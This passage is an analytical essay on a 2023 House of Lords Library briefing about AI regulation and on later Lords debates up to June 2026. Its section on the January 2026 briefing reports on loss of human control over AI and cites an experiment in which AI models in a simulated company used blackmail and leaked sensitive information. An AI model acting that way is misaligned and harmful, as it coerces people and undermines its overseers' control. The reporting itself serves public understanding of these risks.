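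Tobin's account of the US relies entirely on an April 2023 article by Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. Engler described federal policy as based on risk, specific to each sector and spread across many agencies. The White House had issued guidance, but agencies had followed it unevenly. The US had done more through measures other than regulation, such as publishing a framework for managing AI risks, testing facial recognition software and funding research. Engler thought that the US and EU agreed on principles but were heading for "significant misalignment" on many specific uses, especially online platforms and decisions about people's economic lives.

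This account soon became outdated. On 21 July 2023, three days after the briefing and three days before the debate, the White House announced voluntary safety commitments from seven AI companies. In October President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to give the government their safety test results. President Trump revoked that order on returning to office in January 2025. His administration renamed the federal AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and in December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

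Presidents made all these changes without new legislation from Congress, so a successor could easily undo them. Engler's point about uneven policy has therefore held up better than the details. American decisions also now affect what the UK can do. Narayan told Parliament that ministers had been working with the AI companies and the US government "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release. Tobin compares the UK and the US as if each could choose its policy independently, which was already doubtful in 2023, when most leading models were American.

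### China and international rules

The motion before the Lords covered regulation "internationally", but Tobin gives no section to China or to any international body. Chinese regulators had published binding rules for public generative AI services on 13 July 2023, five days before the briefing. He could hardly have analysed them in that time, but China had already regulated recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, was also drafting a treaty on AI, which the UK signed in September 2024. Tobin mentions only the planned UK summit and, in one sentence, a new G7 forum called the Hiroshima AI process.

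The government has since come to prefer international agreement. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants a "new global code" for AI to follow the UK's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, according to Breese. In his October speech, Narayan argued that countries can't isolate themselves from models that anyone can download. He has a point, but a global code can't replace national law, because someone still has to enforce the code. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants both domestic legislation and an international convention.

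### Ending on Blair and Hague

Tobin closes with "Potential lessons for the UK?", a section he took from the Blair-Hague report. Blair and Hague thought the EU risked overregulating AI and becoming a less relevant market. They quoted the Large-scale Artificial Intelligence Open Network, a group that supports open AI research, which warned that a "one-size-fits-all" law would favour large companies. They thought the US spent too little on its own expertise and could end up relying on industry to set the standards.

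As evidence of the American weakness, they compared NASA's budget at the height of the space race, $42bn in today's money, with the $1.73bn that the US spent on AI research in 2022. The first figure is NASA's whole budget in its peak year, while the second leaves out defence spending, a major source of American AI funding. Tobin repeats the figures without comment.

Blair and Hague recommended that the UK:

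- diverge from EU regulation, while letting British companies have their models assessed against EU standards if they wanted to export
- broadly align with American standards at first, and build a coalition of countries around a national AI laboratory called Sentinel
- set up an AI regulator in the medium term, working closely with Sentinel

An impartial briefing can properly report advice like this. Tobin says whose it is, puts a question mark in the heading, and can point to authors from both main parties. But Blair and Hague agreed with each other, so including both parties didn't provide a balance of views on policy. Nobody in the section argues for regulating sooner or for staying close to EU rules, which would have suited companies selling in both markets. Hague was also a member of the House of Lords, which the briefing was meant to inform.

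Tobin also doesn't compare the government's position on a new AI regulator with that of Blair and Hague. Ministers had said that there would be no new regulator, but Blair and Hague wanted one. He reports the two positions in different parts of the paper. A comparison would have been useful to peers, who could have asked the minister about the disagreement.

The UK has since followed much of the Blair-Hague advice, though not necessarily because of the report. It dissolved the AI Council and did not copy the EU's AI Act. The AI Security Institute does much of the testing and research that Blair and Hague wanted from Sentinel. But they had imagined Sentinel as the "brain" of a regulator, and there is still no regulator. According to a Guardian report cited by Constantin, officials now fear that creating one could make the institute lose its early access to American models.

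## What did peers take from it, and what did the Library write next?

The debate on 24 July 2023 lasted just under three hours. According to Hansard (2023), 28 peers spoke, 15 of them crossbenchers, and the House agreed the motion without a vote. Most speakers had about five minutes, so a ready-made summary of the subject was useful.

### Traces of the briefing in the speeches

Lord Bassam of Brighton, who spoke for the Labour opposition, was the only peer to name the Library briefing, and he did so twice. He first used its example of banks using AI to spot suspicious transactions and added some of his own, such as apps that sort a customer's spending into categories. Later he cited the briefing on how AI's risks "extend further still", before raising worries about cheating in education and about jobs.

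Much of the speech by Lord Bilimoria, a former president of the CBI, follows the briefing, though he did not name it. He listed all 15 of Bernard Marr's risks in their original order, giving the existential risk its own sentence at the end. He listed benefits in the same order as the European Parliament, from safer cars to defence. He then gave PwC's figure of 7% of jobs, Google chief executive Sundar Pichai's call for regulation, the BCS report on helping AI to "grow up", and the Russell Group's view of AI in universities. He could have found any one of these elsewhere, but it is very unlikely that he found them all elsewhere and put them in nearly the same order as the briefing.

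Lord St John of Bletso and Lord Harries of Pentregarth also came close to the briefing's wording. The table shows the closest matches.

| Speaker | Library briefing | Speech |
|---|---|---|
| Lord Bilimoria | "Such transformative technology brings both risks and benefits" | Identical |
| Lord St John | General AI "remains a theoretical concept and has not yet been achieved" | Identical |
| Lord St John | Generative AI "could add trillions of dollars in value to the global economy" | Identical |
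| Lord St John | "adapt quickly to the changes AI is already delivering" | "adapt quickly to the challenges that AI is already delivering" |
| Lord Harries | "spearhead the adoption and regulation of the technology in the UK" | "spearhead the adaptation and regulation of technology in the UK" |

St John's sentence about general AI is the strangest of these, because ChatGPT wrote it for the text box in part 1 of the briefing. He used its claim that general AI did not exist to argue in Parliament that there was no existential threat "while the focus is on narrow AI". That argument overlooks systems like ChatGPT, which fall between narrow and general AI. He probably took the sentence from the briefing, since his short speech matches it in other places, but he could have got it directly from ChatGPT, as two other peers said they had tried chatbots while preparing.

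Peers left out some of the Library's caution when they spoke in the chamber. PwC had called a neutral effect on employment the most plausible assumption, but St John called it "generally accepted". Bilimoria cited PwC's 7% figure without saying that it covered only five years or that the figures for later years were much higher. Hansard also prints "suitable regulatory framework" as a quotation from Pichai, although the words in the briefing are Tobin's paraphrase.

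Harries was describing the replacement of the AI Council by the Foundation Model Taskforce. He attributed the description to the government ("they say"), though Tobin wrote the sentence. The briefing had been unclear about what the taskforce was for, and Harries then asked for "a much clearer remit". He had been a member of the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, where a group of scientists looks out for new developments and reports them to a committee that considers the law and ethics. He wanted the taskforce to do something similar for AI.

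The evidence that Lord Skidelsky used the briefing is weaker. He listed six of the Future of Life Institute's seven recommendations in the briefing's order, but the institute's paper used the same order, so he may have read that. He also gave an exact date for the pause letter and said it covered systems more powerful than ChatGPT (the threshold was actually GPT-4). Neither detail is in the briefing, so he must have used another source.

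Matching words are strong evidence that a peer used the briefing, but not proof, because the peer and the Library could have drawn on the same article. Other organisations had also written to peers. Lord Browne of Ladyton mentioned briefings "we all received" about AI in policing and benefit fraud investigations, and Baroness Primarolo thanked the TUC for its examples from workplaces. Repeating the Library's words is not improper, since the Library writes briefings to inform speeches. On this evidence, four of the 28 speeches appear to draw on the briefing, or five if Skidelsky's is included, and only Bilimoria relied on it at length.

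### Extinction

Peers discussed extinction much more fully than the Library had. Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, spent most of his speech on it, with help from an AI researcher at Cambridge. He read out the Center for AI Safety's statement, listed companies whose leaders had signed it, and said they were "shouting 'Fire!'". He also asked whether anyone would board an aeroplane if its engineers gave it a 5% chance of crashing. The comparison somewhat overstates how well AI forecasters can estimate the risk, because they have no equivalent of the past crashes that aircraft engineers can study.

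Lord Ravensdale borrowed his argument from the economist Martin Weitzman, who had justified heavy spending on climate change by the worst outcomes, even if they were unlikely. Ravensdale wanted to treat superintelligence the same way, so his argument did not depend on a precise probability. He compared the arrival of superintelligence to the arrival in 1519 of Cortés, who conquered an empire of millions within months with a few hundred men.

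St John said he had heard on a podcast the day before that 50% of leading AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction through loss of control. The briefing had left out this figure, which is probably a rounded version of the 2022 survey result in the Future of Life Institute's footnote. He found the figure alarming but did not share the researchers' concern.

The other doubters disagreed with Fairfax to differing degrees:

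- Baroness Stowell of Beeston, who chaired the Lords Communications and Digital Committee, was the most sceptical. She did not want "scaremongering about the future" to distract from present opportunities and risks.
- Lord Giddens, a sociologist, did not "wholly agree" that AI was an existential threat. Science depends on social institutions, he said, and machines can't simply replace those.
- Lord Rees of Ludlow, an astronomer, thought talk of extinction "may be scaremongering" but considered the misuse or failure of AI a potential threat on the scale of a pandemic. He worried less about a takeover than about people coming to depend on networks whose breakdown could spread around the world.

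Rees's view was closer to Fairfax's than it sounds, since the extinction statement also compared the risk from AI to pandemics. None of the three really answered Ravensdale. If a small chance of catastrophe justifies spending money now, a sceptic would have to argue that the chance is negligible or that the spending would achieve nothing. Showing that the catastrophe is unlikely, or that some people exaggerate it, is not enough.

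### Whether to legislate

Ravensdale thought the white paper sensible but partly overtaken by events. At a minimum, he wanted the government to make its five principles legally binding by statute "in the near term". He also sketched an AI bill that would set up a research organisation and give regulators new powers and money.

Lord Clement-Jones, the Liberal Democrat spokesman, said the white paper diagnosed the risks well but amounted to "toothless exhortation" by regulators, and would do nothing in fields that had no regulator. He wanted risk-based rules for all sectors, with extra rules for some, such as finance. Lord Udny-Lister, a Conservative, thought the government had the balance right and should never copy the EU's "prescriptive and restrictive" approach. The briefing's account of the white paper included no criticism like Clement-Jones's.

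Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, replied for the government. He called the white paper "a first step" and said ministers were "unafraid to take further steps if needed", but he did not promise a bill or say what would make one necessary. He said new central functions inside government would monitor risks, including existential ones. He was more definite on copyright, saying that copying works to extract data infringes copyright unless a licence or an exception allows it.

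Ravensdale quoted his eight-year-old's advice about AI, "We should stop inventing it, Daddy," and ended by saying he hoped for an AI bill in that autumn's King's Speech.

### The committee inquiry and Lord Holmes's bill

Stowell had used her speech to invite evidence for her committee's inquiry into large language models. The committee published its report on 2 February 2024. Lewis Silkin's *UK regulation of AI and large language models* (2024) says the committee supported the government's overall approach but thought it had "pivoted too far" towards high-stakes AI safety. The committee wanted more attention to opportunities and near-term risks. Tech Monitor quoted Stowell's warning that the UK could miss "a potential AI gold rush".

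The conclusion fits both what Stowell had said in July and the design of the inquiry. She had told the House that the committee would look at how the models were likely to develop over three years. Fairfax had cited predictions of catastrophe within five to 20 years, so most of what worried him fell outside that period.

Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative, suggested in the July debate that large companies put an AI officer on their boards. In November he introduced a private member's bill (a bill from a parliamentarian who is not a minister) on AI. According to Kennedys' *The future of UK AI regulation*, the bill's main aim is to create a central "AI Authority" to oversee how regulators deal with AI.

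The Library wrote a guide to this bill too, and warned that the bill would be "a departure from the UK government's current approach". According to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]*, Clement-Jones read this warning out, praised the guide and then complained of the government's "timidity". Birketts' *Unpacking the UK's approach to AI regulation* reports that most speakers wanted a regulatory body of some kind. Stowell feared that an AI Authority would make it harder for new companies to enter the market and so leave more power with the largest ones.

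The bill had not become law by the 2024 election, and Holmes reintroduced it unchanged, according to Whittaker's *AI Regulations for the UK?*. The reintroduced bill, from March 2025, never got beyond its first reading, the formal stage at which a bill enters the House (RPC's *Part 1* gives the dates).

### The January 2026 briefing

On 8 January 2026 Fairfax returned to the subject with a question for short debate, which gives peers about an hour to press a minister. He quoted Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, who had warned of future AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control". The House of Lords Library prepared a briefing that referred readers to Tobin's 2023 paper for the general risks of AI. It also explained how people could lose control of AI, which Tobin had not explained.

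The Library described two ways people could lose control of AI. In "passive" loss of control, people stop supervising AI properly. Its decisions may be too fast or complex to follow, people may trust it too much, or competition may push organisations to automate more than they can oversee. In "active" loss of control, the system itself undermines human control. Someone might design it to do so, or developers might set goals that lead it to behave in ways they did not intend. The Library cited an experiment in a simulated company, in which AI models with harmless business goals used blackmail and leaked sensitive information.

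The 2026 briefing's sources were also much stronger than the Marr article behind Tobin's entry on existential risk. Its 44 numbered references include MI5, the AI Security Institute and the *International AI safety report*, which 30 countries commissioned. Ten of the 18 references in the background section cite that report, so the account of loss of control depends heavily on one document, although a great many experts contributed to the report.

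Unlike Tobin, the Library discussed how likely this was. It wrote that experts agreed existing systems could not undermine human control, that some of the necessary abilities were improving, and that experts disagreed about when, "if ever", the danger would become significant. It also cited an article by sceptics.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to Tobin. He had to cover the whole subject, while Fairfax's question was only about control, and the international report did not exist in July 2023. But the Library still did not mention the extinction statement, and peers again had to supply it. In the debate, according to Hansard (2026), Fairfax and Lord Goldsmith of Richmond Park quoted it, and Baroness Ritchie of Downpatrick cited its signatories. Fairfax and Ritchie both thanked ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, for helping them prepare.

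Camrose, by then speaking for the opposition, thanked the Library for its "very helpful notes" and said they included a definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI). The January briefing defines superintelligence but not AGI. He may have confused the two terms or followed the link to the 2023 briefing, which does define AGI.

### A moratorium on superintelligence

Three weeks later, on 29 January, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked the government whether it would propose an international moratorium on developing superintelligent AI. Peers were more worried than in 2023 and disagreed mainly about whether a ban could work (Hansard, 2026). Hunt pointed out that countries had agreed treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons in difficult times. Lord Tarassenko, an engineer, thought a moratorium would be unenforceable and preferred a commission on the ethics of superintelligence. He also wanted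 the government to consider legally requiring companies to open their models for safety testing.

Lord Markham, for the Conservatives, argued that superintelligence would be easier to build in secret than nuclear weapons, so a "one-sided moratorium" would help North Korea or al-Qaeda build it first. Hunt had asked for an international agreement, so Markham was partly objecting to something Hunt had not proposed. Goldsmith had also said on 8 January that the most advanced systems need scarce chips and enormous data centres, which governments can monitor. That is a reason to doubt that superintelligence would be easier to hide than nuclear weapons. Markham's point would be stronger if developers learned to build such systems with far less computing power.

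Lord Strasburger also cited a survey figure, saying that "a majority" of researchers in 2022 had given at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. If he meant the same survey, the reported share had grown, without a new survey, from just under half to St John's 50% and then to a majority.

Baroness Lloyd of Effra, the minister, said existing regulators should regulate most AI systems "at the point of use". She did not offer a moratorium and said she could not speculate about further legislation.

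### Cross-sector legislation

Holmes secured another short debate for 4 June 2026, on the case for an AI bill covering every sector. The Library wrote *AI regulation in the UK: Debate on the need for cross-sector legislation* for it. In the summary, the Library notes that the government once planned an AI bill but has since chosen "a more targeted approach". It then reports that supporters think a general law is necessary to deal with a broad range of risks, while critics think it could stifle innovation. This presents the choice more evenly than Tobin's closing section on Blair and Hague.

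The Library has also begun to cover, in other briefings, some of the subjects that Tobin gave a line each. One briefing, on AI and human relationships, covers Marr's twelfth risk, the loss of human connection. His sixth, the concentration of power, comes up in another on digital sovereignty.

In the debate, Clement-Jones called the AI bill a manifesto commitment "abandoned without explanation" (Hansard, 2026). Rees made much the same speech as in 2023, but he now said that talk of extinction "may be an exaggeration", where before he had said it "may be scaremongering". Lord Harper, a Conservative, opposed a single AI regulator but wanted a short law requiring existing regulators to adopt a set of principles. That is close to the minimum Ravensdale had asked for three years earlier, and to the duty proposed in Harper's own party's white paper.

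Harper also asked why the government had dropped its plan. Lloyd replied that AI has a wide range of uses and that existing regulators understand their own sectors. This is a reasonable argument for leaving a medical AI system to the medicines regulator, but a weaker one for the most powerful general models, which the original promise covered. Lord Watson of Invergowrie had already pointed out that some of their risks arise during development, before anyone uses them. Holmes then asked what happens in a field with no competent regulator, the gap that Clement-Jones had raised in July 2023. Lloyd began her answer by saying that all regulation involves a balance.
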